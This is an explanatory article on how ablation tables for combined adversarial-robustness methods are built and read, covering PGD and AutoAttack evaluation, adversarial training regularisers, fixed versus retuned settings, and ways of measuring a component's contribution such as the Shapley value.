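# Ablation tables for combined robustness methods: how they are built and how to read them

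## Adversarial training, its regularisers and the ablation table

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to see. The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on such altered images. Many papers add other techniques to it, such as averaging the model's weights or softening the training labels. A paper that combines several of these techniques usually includes an ablation table, for which the authors remove one technique at a time and measure accuracy under attack again. If accuracy falls every time, they conclude that the techniques are complementary. Whether that follows depends on what the numbers in the table measure, and therefore on how researchers attack and train these models.

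### Attacks and robust accuracy

An attacker who could change an image without limit could swap it for another, so researchers set a perturbation limit in advance. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. Each pixel has three colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes a public leaderboard for robust models. It defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. If an adversarial example exists but the attack misses it, the image still counts as correct. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on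 the true one, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to make the loss grow. One step reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

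Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\alpha$ the step size. The operator $\Pi$ moves the result back into the set $S$ of allowed perturbations if a step leaves it. PGD-10, a fairly weak attack that needs little compute, takes ten such steps, commonly of 2/255 each.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to a loss function whose gradient vanishes when the model is very confident. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients.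 On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 models. Some of those defences had relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker without making the model robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark that the field widely considers most reliable.

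Even an ordinary model scores differently under PGD and AutoAttack. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a small network, ResNet-18, by plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It kept 53.58% accuracy under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack.

### Training against the attack

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that procedure and wrote the result as a min-max problem:

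$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the formula's inner maximum, the attacker picks the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss for an image $x$ with label $y$. Training then picks the weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the data $D$. In practice, the program only approximates the inner maximum by running a few PGD steps against the current weights for each batch of images. It then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. The best public model listed in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack, with a much larger network.

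Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer training hurts in adversarial training, though it rarely does in ordinary deep learning. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD-10 shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. By the end of training this had fallen to 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They named the effect robust overfitting. When they used early stopping, keeping the checkpoint from before the decline, plain adversarial training matched nearly all the more elaborate methods published up to then.

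Many techniques in ablation tables work at least partly by reducing robust overfitting, so two of them may be recovering the same lost robust accuracy.

### The regularisers

A regulariser is a change to training that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Seven regularisers appear repeatedly in papers on combined methods, and they act on different parts of the training procedure.

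Three of the regularisers act on the weights. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which penalises large weights. It is so common that papers often mention it only among the settings, but Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different value could cut robust accuracy by more than 7 points. They thought this was enough to outweigh the gains of many proposed methods.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and moves it slightly towards the current weights, $\theta$, at each step: $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses $\tau = 0.999$. The copy does not affect training, and researchers test it in place of the final weights.

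Adversarial weight perturbation applies the min-max idea a second time, to the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) writes the adversarial loss as $\rho(w)$, a function of the weights $w$, and solves $\min_w \max_{v} \rho(w+v)$, where $v$ is a small worst-case change to the weights, limited in each layer to a fixed fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. The aim is a "flat" loss, which stays low when the weights change slightly.

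Two more regularisers act on the labels. Normally the training target for an image is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing lowers the 1 and raises the 0s, for example to 0.91 and 0.01 when there are ten classes. The gain is usually modest. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Pang and colleagues, the best setting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 49.24%. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured a rise from 51.80% to 51.99% with a larger network and a different strong attack.

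Self-distillation takes the softened target from a network of the same design instead of from a fixed rule. In one experiment, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* used an earlier checkpoint of a training run as the teacher and trained a new network to reproduce its output probabilities. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) also trains on labels softened by self-distillation.

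Data augmentation changes the training images. Random crops and flips are routine; stronger versions blank out a patch (Cutout), paste in part of another image (CutMix) or blend two images (MixUp). Rice and colleagues found that such methods gave no improvement over early stopping alone. Rebuffi and colleagues then showed that they help when combined with weight averaging. With averaging, CutMix beat ordinary cropping by 3.06 points, although without it the two reached about the same peak.

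The TRADES loss, finally, replaces the quantity that training minimises. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced it as a sum of two terms, here in their usual form:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy CE, rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL, penalises any difference between the model's outputs on an image and on its attacked version $x'$. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms, and *SORA* (2026) uses 6, the customary value for CIFAR-10.

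The seven may be less distinct than these descriptions suggest. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compared four methods, including TRADES and plain adversarial training with early stopping, and found that all four flatten the loss around the weights, though none was designed to. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* reports the same flattening from self-distillation, and Rebuffi and colleagues cite an argument that weight averaging also has this effect. It is therefore unclear whether two regularisers have different effects or the same one.

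### The ablation table

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into the field in a 1974 tutorial on speech-recognition systems. He took it from biology, where it means removing part of an organism to find out what that part does. Engineers had designed each part of a speech system but could not tell how much it added to the performance of the whole. Ablation requires a system that still works, if less well, with a part missing. Paul Cohen and Adele Howe later discussed a related method, in which the experimenter replaces a component instead of removing it.

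Ablation tables in robustness work are normally removal tables, with one row for the full method and one row for each version that leaves out a single component. Subtracting one of these versions' scores from the full method's score gives the leave-one-out effect of the missing component. Many removal tables lack a row for the baseline, the version without any of the studied components.

*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses three components to defend a text classifier built on the language model BERT. Adversarial training perturbs the word representations while the classifier learns. Denoising uses an added layer, trained to predict random noise, to clean up the classifier's internal representation of a text in five steps. Ensembling makes ten noisy copies of that representation, denoises each and averages them. The test texts are news articles from AGNews, which sorts them by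 topic, and the three attacks rewrite words or characters until the predicted topic changes. The scores are the percentages of 1,000 texts still classified correctly, averaged over five seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run).

| Version | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.5 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| Without ensembling | 64.2 | 65.8 | 54.9 |
| Without denoising | 57.1 | 58.4 | 47.7 |
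| Without adversarial training | 80.3 | 80.9 | 80.5 |

Removing ensembling lowers accuracy by 20.3 points under TextFooler, 20.2 under TextBugger and 29.7 under BERT-Attack. Removing denoising lowers it more, by 27.4 to 36.9 points. The defence applies both steps when it classifies a text. Removing adversarial training, which takes place at an earlier stage, lowers accuracy by only 4.1 to 5.1 points.

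Li and colleagues conclude that denoising and ensembling both contribute significantly. They also infer from the small drop in the last row that the defence does not depend on a specific method of adversarial training. Another result in their paper supports this claim better, since a version built on a different training method scores almost as well (82.7% under TextFooler).

The main results also contain two rows that the removal table leaves out. Under TextFooler, BERT keeps 10.2% accuracy with no defence and 54.7% with adversarial training alone (56.5% under TextBugger and 44.6% under BERT-Attack). Adversarial training therefore raises an undefended model's accuracy under TextFooler by 44.5 points, while removing it from the full method lowers accuracy by 4.2 points.

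A recent table from image classification is less tidy. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a low-compute form of adversarial training that uses a one-step attack. The first component, budget allocation, gives smaller perturbations to images on which the network is unsure. Label adjustment changes the softened labels of misclassified images, and gradient smoothing penalises differences between the network's outputs on two perturbed versions of an image. The rows below are for CIFAR-10, at the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 score. C&W is an attack with a different loss function.

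| Version | No attack | PGD-10 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.67 | 60.44 | 49.86 |
| Without budget allocation | 81.70 | 59.54 | 49.58 |
| Without label adjustment | 80.38 | 58.21 | 50.87 |
| Without gradient smoothing | 84.32 | 58.71 | 49.08 |

Each of the three removals lowers the PGD-10 score, by 0.90, 2.23 and 1.73 points. But removing label adjustment raises the C&W score by 1.01 points, and removing gradient smoothing raises accuracy on unaltered images by 1.65 points. The PGD-10 pattern also depends on the checkpoint. In a second set of rows, where the full method's figures come from the last checkpoint, removing budget allocation raises the PGD-10 score from 59.70% to 59.79%. Zhao and colleagues mention the C&W gain and claim only that the full method strikes the best balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy, which is a more careful conclusion than many papers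 draw.

### From the drops to "complementary"

Papers often draw the stronger conclusion, under various names. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) covers how to make small synthetic training sets that yield robust models. It switches two components on and off and credits the pair with robustness "unattainable by either component in isolation". Lee and colleagues call their variant of label smoothing orthogonal to weight averaging and report that adding averaging raised robust accuracy from 53.98% to 55.91%, but their comparison has no row for averaging alone.

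Set out in full, the step from a removal table to the claim that the components are complementary needs six premises.

1. The rows differ only in the component that the label names, and each version ran with settings that suit it. If the best weight decay changes once a component is gone, part of the drop comes from the wrong weight decay.
2. The drop in a row measures what the missing component contributes. For adversarial training in DiffuseDef, one would have to prefer 4.2 points to 44.5, or explain why both are right.
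3. Drops in every row show that the components are complementary. This premise turns several separate comparisons with the full method into a claim about how the components act together, and its truth depends on what "complementary" means.
4. The drops are larger than chance would produce. Two runs of the same method with different seeds also differ, and a drop of 0.90 points counts for something only if such differences are usually smaller.
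5. The score measures robustness. Zhao and colleagues' removal table has no AutoAttack column, but their main results do: the full method leads TDAT, an earlier method, by 4.08 points under PGD-10 and by 0.02 under AutoAttack.
6. The result holds beyond the setup that produced it. The DiffuseDef removals cover one dataset and three attacks, whereas authors tend to state complementarity as a property of the components themselves.

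## What it means to remove a component

The row label "without weight averaging" can describe several different experiments. The researchers may have trained a new network without averaging, or trained once and tested the final weights instead of the averaged ones. They may have retuned the learning rate for that row or kept the old one. Each choice can give a different drop. The label therefore doesn't give enough detail to check the first premise, that the rows differ only in the named component and that each version ran with suitable settings.

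### Ways of taking a component out

The simplest way to remove a component is to delete it from the training program, train a new network from scratch and test it. This works for components that modify something already there. Without label smoothing or Cutout, for example, the program still has labels and images to train on. The drop in performance is then the difference between two complete training methods, which is what most readers assume a removal table reports.

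Some components can be replaced but not removed. A network needs an activation function, the non-linear operation that each unit applies to its input, because without one its layers collapse into a single linear map. Pang and colleagues tried different activation functions in ResNet-18. The network had 53.58% accuracy under PGD-10 with ReLU, the usual choice, which turns negative inputs into zero. It had 54.30% with Softplus, a smooth curve close to ReLU, and 49.12% with the S-shaped Tanh. So ReLU adds 4.46 points compared with Tanh and loses 0.72 compared with Softplus. A substitution measures an advantage over one particular alternative, so the number means little unless the row names that alternative.

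A well-chosen substitute can also be more informative than deletion. Self-distillation softens the training labels by an amount that varies from image to image, depending on the teacher's predictions. Deleting it removes both the softening and the variation. Replacing it with label smoothing of about the same average strength keeps the softening, so the drop in performance isolates what the teacher's image-specific predictions add.

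Many regularisers enter the loss as a term with a coefficient, and setting the coefficient to zero takes one edit. This deletes weight decay, but in TRADES, setting the coefficient $\beta$ to 0 leaves only the cross-entropy on unaltered images, so the network never trains on an attacked image and ends up with almost no robust accuracy. The drop in such a row would measure the value of adversarial training as a whole. Authors who write "without TRADES" normally mean that they substituted the plain adversarial loss, and the difference is then a point or two.

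Finally, an experimenter can train the full method once and switch off a component, such as weight averaging, at test time. *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines averaging with distillation, and its published code has an optional flag in the test command that selects the averaged weights. Without the flag, the command tests the ordinary weights. The averaged copy plays no part in training, so testing the ordinary weights gives the same result as retraining without averaging, provided the random choices are the same.

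Testing a model's unaveraged weights and training without weight averaging are different ablations when training depends on the average. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, the teacher that supplies the soft labels is a running average of the student's weights. Testing the student's own weights removes averaging from the final model but not from the labels it learned from. Deleting the average also removes the teacher, and self-distillation with it. A row can remove averaging and keep self-distillation only by using a different teacher, such as an earlier checkpoint, which makes it a substitution.

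Test-time removal is also misleading when the rest of the network has adapted to the component. A classifier trained on denoised inputs will do badly without the denoiser, because it now receives inputs unlike those it trained on. A classifier trained without a denoiser might do considerably better. Bypassing the denoiser shows how far the trained model depends on it, which is useful to know if the denoiser may fail in operation, but it is a poor estimate of how much worse the model would be if it had been trained without one. Test-time removal is impossible for components that act only during training, such as softened labels or the adversarial training in DiffuseDef.

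### What else leaves with the component

Even a clean deletion can change more than the component named in the row label. Distillation needs a teacher, and Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, list having to train one beforehand among the limitations of their method. The method of Chen and colleagues needs two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained in the ordinary way, so removing distillation reduces the number of training runs from three to one.

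That matters to a reader with a fixed budget, who will want to know what the version without teachers could do with the computation it saves. More epochs would be a poor use of it, since longer adversarial training leads to robust overfitting, but a different network might be a better one. Dong and colleagues obtained 49.05% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 and carefully tuned distillation. Plain adversarial training of WideResNet-28-5 gave 49.85%, although that network has fewer parameters (9.1 million against 11.2 million). The comparison is not exact, because WideResNet-28-5 probably needs more computation per image, but it shows how a removal row trained with a third of the computation can make the component look more useful than it is.

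Removals can also change the training data. Rice and colleagues tried several remedies for robust overfitting, and only data augmentation with semi-supervised learning did better than early stopping. This remedy also trains on unlabelled images. Even so, its test performance varied wildly from epoch to epoch, and only some checkpoints were better. Removing this component takes away both the extra images and the technique for using them, so the row in the ablation table cannot separate their effects. A better control would keep the images and label them in the simplest way available.

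The least visible side effect concerns the learning rate. Suppose that a loss consists of one half of the cross-entropy with the true labels and one half of a distillation term. Call the gradients of the two terms $g_1$ and $g_2$, the learning rate $\eta$ and the weight decay $w$. One update of the weights is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\tfrac{1}{2} g_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} g_2 + w\theta\right)$$

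If the authors remove distillation by setting its coefficient to zero, the update becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\tfrac{1}{2} g_1 + w\theta\right) = \theta - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\left(g_1 + 2w\theta\right)$$

Leaving the remaining loss coefficient at one half is equivalent to training on the true labels with half the learning rate and twice the weight decay. These two changes partly offset each other over a long run in layers followed by batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, but not in every layer. Neither change appears in the row label. Raising the coefficient to 1 avoids the problem.

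With more than two terms, there may be no single correct way to reassign the weight of the one removed. Dong and colleagues give the ordinarily trained teacher a fixed weight of 0.2 in their two-teacher version of the method. If that teacher is removed, giving its weight to the true labels makes the training targets harder, while giving it to the adversarially trained teacher keeps them soft. Both rows could be labeled "without the second teacher", but they might not show the same drop.

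### Fixed and retuned settings

The rest of the premise concerns settings that belong to no single component: the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs, and the weight decay unless it is under study. Researchers usually choose these while developing the full method. If they then keep them for every other row, each reduced version runs with settings chosen for the full method.

A little notation separates the two things that such a row measures. Let $S(F, h)$ be the robust accuracy of the full method $F$ with settings $h$, and $S(R, h)$ that of the reduced version $R$. Let $h_F$ and $h_R$ be the settings that suit each of them best. Then the drop in a table with fixed settings is

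$$S(F,h_F) - S(R,h_F) = \big[S(F,h_F) - S(R,h_R)\big] + \big[S(R,h_R) - S(R,h_F)\big]$$

The first bracket is the retuned drop, the difference between the two versions when each runs with its own best settings. The second is what the reduced version loses by running with settings other than its own best, which cannot be negative by the definition of $h_R$. Apart from chance variation, settings tuned for the full method can therefore only make a component look more valuable than it is, and they can do so in every row of the table. If the settings come from a standard recipe for plain adversarial training, a component can instead look less valuable than it is, because the full method may then be the version with unsuitable settings.

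Pang and colleagues show how large the second bracket can get in adversarial training. They first collected the settings of 21 published methods, all trained on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, the batch size from 32 to 256 and the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.3. Four papers used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Only two stopped training early. Pang and colleagues then changed one setting at a time from a default recipe and reported the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy in each case. For the large network WideResNet-34-10, weight decay had the following effect.

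| Weight decay | No attack | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Accuracy rises by 7.15 points under PGD-10 and by 5.76 under AutoAttack between the lowest and highest weight decay values. All three values were in common use. Accuracy on unaltered images changes by less than 0.3 points, so an author who checked only that accuracy would not notice that the reduced version's weight decay was wrong.

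A smaller weight decay made the network learn faster at first but overfit sooner. Pang and colleagues therefore tested whether cutting the learning rate earlier, before overfitting began, would make the small values competitive. Even with the earlier cut, a weight decay of 0.0005 gave the most robust network. This matters for removal tables because it shows that good checkpoint selection does not make the other settings harmless.

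Their experiment on batch size comes close to a direct comparison of fixed and retuned rows. The batch size is the number of images the program processes before each update. In one series they changed it and left the learning rate at 0.1. In the other they scaled the learning rate in proportion, so doubling the batch size also doubled the rate. These are the PGD-10 results for WideResNet-34-10.

| Batch size | Learning rate kept at 0.1 | Learning rate scaled |
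|---|---|---|
| 128 | 56.60 | 56.60 |
| 256 | 52.90 | 56.09 |
| 512 | 50.17 | 55.49 |

Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 images appears to lower the score by 6.43 points when the learning rate is fixed, but by only 1.11 points when the rate is scaled to match. More than four fifths of the apparent effect of batch size came from a learning rate that no longer suited it. The scaling rule is only a rule of thumb, so a proper search over learning rates might have narrowed the difference further.

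There is still a good case for fixed settings. When each row contains one change, readers know exactly what the authors did and can repeat it. With retuning, authors must also decide how hard to search for each row, and they have little incentive to search hard for a version they hope will do worse. Picking the best of several runs also favours lucky ones, and if the authors use the test images to pick, the scores will be too high.

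A table with three components needs four training runs. Trying every combination of three weight decay values and three learning rates for each row raises that to 36. With five seeds per setting, the total rises from 20 runs to 180. Adversarial training makes each run computationally intensive, because an attack with ten steps needs ten extra gradient computations for each weight update.

Whether to retune after removing a component depends on the claim the ablation is meant to support. With all other settings fixed, the drop in robust accuracy measures the effect of removing the component from that particular recipe. This is not enough to support a claim that the components are complementary, because a different weight decay, for example, might make up for the missing component. In that case the full method did not need the component, but a row that keeps the old weight decay cannot show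 this.

Pang and colleagues call for consistent implementation details so that comparisons between methods are fair, but they also encourage researchers to re-implement earlier defences with carefully tuned settings, since an effective method may look weak under poor ones. Their own tables mix the two policies. Most rows keep the default weight decay of 0.0005, but Tanh and three other activation functions use a tenth of that because the default gave much worse results. The 49.12% figure for Tanh therefore reflects retuning, and ReLU's advantage would have looked larger at fixed settings.

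For a table meant to support complementarity, retuning seems to me the wrong thing to skip entirely, though a full search is rarely necessary.

Authors can retune only the settings that the missing component plausibly affects, and give every row, including the full method, the same number of tuning trials on held-out validation images.

### Early stopping and the neglected baseline

The number of training epochs is also a setting, and retuning it changed the field's view of a whole group of methods. Until 2020, most papers compared their new method with plain adversarial training that had run to the end of its schedule, well into robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training early, it performed about as well as nearly all the new methods, including TRADES. On CIFAR-10 it misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images, against 43.4% for TRADES. They also found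 that early stopping lowered the error from 31.1% to 28.4% under a different perturbation limit, which restricts the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value.

In the notation above, the earlier papers compared $S(F,h_F)$ with a baseline at unsuitable settings, and most of the difference came from the second bracket. Rice and colleagues also found little gain from adding explicit penalties on the size of the weights to early stopping. If every row of a removal table is trained to the last epoch, stopping earlier might therefore recover much of what the components appear to contribute.

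Pang and colleagues noticed that the original TRADES code already stopped early, one epoch after the learning rate cut, so early stopping could not explain why the plain baseline had caught up with TRADES. They also found that TRADES had used a weight decay of 0.0002 and Rice and colleagues 0.0005, and that the two programs differed in how they started the attack and handled batch normalisation during it. Pang and colleagues retrained both methods at each weight decay. The scores below are for WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack, with the other settings equal.

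| Loss | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.72 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 50.94 | 53.83 |

When both losses use the same weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.22 points at the lower value and 1.64 at the higher. If TRADES keeps its original value and the plain loss gets the better one, TRADES trails by 1.25 points. If the values are swapped, it leads by 5.11. Replacing the plain loss with TRADES can therefore look harmful, modestly useful or very useful, depending on a setting that many tables omit. Rice and colleagues were right that the baseline had been neglected, but their finding somewhat understated the benefit of TRADES.

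### Distillation with and without weight averaging

The clearest case of retuning changing the result of a removal comes from work on robust overfitting. Chen and colleagues proposed to reduce it by using distillation to smooth the network's outputs and weight averaging to smooth its weights. With both added to adversarial training, they reported gains of 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy and 3.72 to 6.68 points in accuracy on unaltered images, across five datasets and three training methods. AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* summarises their loss as a weighted sum of the usual adversarial loss and one distillation term for each of the two teachers.

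Dong and colleagues read this work as showing that averaging and the ordinarily trained teacher were essential additions to distillation from the adversarially trained teacher. They suspected that distillation had merely run with the wrong settings. Two numbers govern it. The temperature $T$ divides the teacher's scores before the program turns them into probabilities, and a value above 1 makes those probabilities more even. The ratio $\lambda$ sets how much of the training target comes from the teacher and how much from the true label:

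$$\text{target} = \lambda\, p_T + (1-\lambda)\, y$$

Here $p_T$ stands for the teacher's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $y$ for the original, unsoftened label. Chen and colleagues recommended $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Dong and colleagues later arrived at $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ for CIFAR-10.

In an invented example with three classes, the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.20 and 0.10. The target is then about 0.76, 0.14 and 0.10 with the recommended settings, and about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13 with the new ones. The new temperature is lower, but the teacher's share is so much larger that the target ends up softer. On this reading, the old settings made distillation too weak for a network that had to rely on it alone.

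Dong and colleagues chose the new values as the pair that made the mixed predictions best fit the true labels of attacked validation images, which takes almost no extra computation once the teacher exists. They did not compare test scores across many training runs. So the objection about computation does not always apply, and the new row's advantage did not come from a search on the test images.

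They then trained a ResNet-18 for 160 epochs in each version and used AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy at the best and last checkpoints. The gap between the two accuracies is their measure of robust overfitting. "Combination" in the table means distillation from both teachers plus weight averaging.

| Version | Distillation settings | Best | Last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | none | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 |
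| Distillation, one teacher | recommended | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 |
| Distillation, one teacher | retuned | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 |
| Combination | recommended | 49.98 | 49.89 | 0.09 |
| Combination | retuned | 50.03 | 50.05 | −0.02 |

Removing averaging and the second teacher from the combination widens the gap from 0.09 to 2.43 points at the recommended settings, but only to 0.25 after retuning. The 2.43-point gap therefore does not show that distillation from one teacher cannot prevent robust overfitting. Retuning also cut the gap of distillation alone on two harder datasets, from 2.19 to 0.12 points on CIFAR-100 and from 0.68 to −0.10 on Tiny ImageNet. On three other networks, the gaps remaining after retuning were 0.03 to 0.46 points.

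At fixed settings, accuracy at the last checkpoint drops by 3.56 points, from 49.89% to 46.33%. One of the two brackets accounts for 2.47 of these points, which disappear when distillation gets its own settings, and the other accounts for the 1.09 that remain. About 70% of the drop therefore came from unsuitable settings. The combination gained only 0.16 points from the change in settings, so the recommended values suited the full method but not the reduced one.

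At the best checkpoint, the drop with fixed settings is 1.22 points, and retuning removes only 0.29 points of it, because early stopping had already undone most of the harm from the poor settings. The full combination's lead over plain adversarial training is also smaller there, at 2.63 points instead of 8.47.

The combination was also sensitive to the averaging settings. In the runs above, averaging began at epoch 80, when the learning rate first fell. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues switched to the setting of Rebuffi and colleagues, in which the averaged copy keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. With the recommended distillation settings, the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.96 points. Starting the average at the beginning of training instead of at epoch 80 barely changed the gap (1.00 points). The rate of averaging therefore seems to matter more than the starting point. This is probably because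 such an average mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, about two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10, so by the end of training it consists almost entirely of overfitted weights.

With the average that was slower to fail but had a short memory, the combination finished at 48.04%. Retuned distillation from a single teacher, without averaging, had finished at 48.80%. A removal table built on these two versions would show that removing averaging and the second teacher raises accuracy by 0.76 points. Once distillation was retuned inside the combination, the averaging settings had little effect on overfitting, with a gap of 0.10 points for the late start and 0.07 for the early one.

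These results show that distillation doesn't need averaging and a second teacher to prevent robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, but the case for combining all three largely holds. With both versions retuned, the combination still beats distillation alone by 0.98 points at the best checkpoint and 1.25 at the last, and by about 0.4 points on unaltered images. Dong and colleagues themselves recommend adding both to their method for better performance. A small gap between the best and last checkpoints also doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy, since a method can have a small gap because it never reached a high peak.

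Fixed settings can also put the full method at a disadvantage. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the combination at its recommended settings reached 47.88% at its best checkpoint, compared with 47.83% for plain adversarial training, and it still lost 1.42 points by the end of training. A removal table made with those settings would have shown almost no gain from the components together, but retuning the distillation settings raised the combination's best score to 50.58%.

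The suitable temperature also depends on the rest of the method. Dong and colleagues arrived at 1.47 for plain adversarial training, 1.12 for TRADES and 2.18 for training with a one-step attack. A table row that replaces the TRADES loss with the plain one but keeps the same temperature therefore changes both the loss and how well the distillation fits it.

The whole exchange lacks a row for averaging alone at a well-chosen rate. Dong and colleagues retested distillation on its own but did not do the same for averaging, which might also close most of the gap. If it does, removing either component would do little harm as long as the other stayed, and the drop from removing each would be a poor measure of what it can do by itself.

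## How much a component contributes

The second premise is that the drop shown in a row measures what the missing component contributes. In DiffuseDef, the defence for text classifiers, adversarial training adds 44.5 points under TextFooler to an undefended classifier, but only 4.2 to one that already has denoising and ensembling. Both numbers are correct, and the second is smaller because that classifier withstands most attacks even without adversarial training.

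A component's contribution therefore depends on which other components are present. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, found the same problem with collections of algorithms for hard computational problems, and called an algorithm's contribution "surprisingly difficult to quantify". Researchers commonly use four measures, which make different assumptions about the other components.

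### Four measures

Let $N$ be the full set of $n$ components and $v(K)$ the robust accuracy of the method with only the components in $K$. The full method scores $v(N)$ and the baseline $v(\varnothing)$.

A removal table gives the leave-one-out effect of component $i$, which is what $i$ adds when everything else is already there:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

The add-one-in effect is what $i$ adds when nothing else is there:

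$$\mathrm{AOI}_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

Many papers print a cumulative table instead. It starts from the baseline, and each later row adds one more component until the last row is the full method. If $P_i$ is the set of components in place before $i$, the step for $i$ is

$$\mathrm{step}_i = v(P_i\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i)$$

In a cumulative table, the first component's step is its add-one-in effect, and the last component's step is its leave-one-out effect. The names vary between authors. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, uses "add-one-in" for the whole cumulative table. According to *HyperSHAP* (2025), "ablation" in work on tuning can mean switching settings one by one from a reference configuration to a new one, which is also cumulative.

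The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For components, one takes every possible order of adding them, records the step for $i$ in each order, and averages the steps:

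$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in order $\pi$.

In *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) compare all four measures as ways to credit the features of an investment strategy. They recommend the Shapley value because its shares always add up to the total gain and interchangeable features always get equal shares. Leave-one-out and add-one-in effects may not add up to the total. The steps of a cumulative table do, but two interchangeable features can get very different amounts.

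### An example with all eight combinations

Suppose that a method has three components, A, B and C, and that its authors train every combination. These are the (invented) robust accuracies.

| None | A | B | C | A+B | A+C | B+C | A+B+C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 51 | 51 | 49 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 53 |

The gains from A and B largely overlap. Either one alone brings the model to 51%, but together they reach only 51.5%. They might both reduce robust overfitting, for instance. C improves the baseline less than A or B does, but its gain is slightly larger when A or B is already included.

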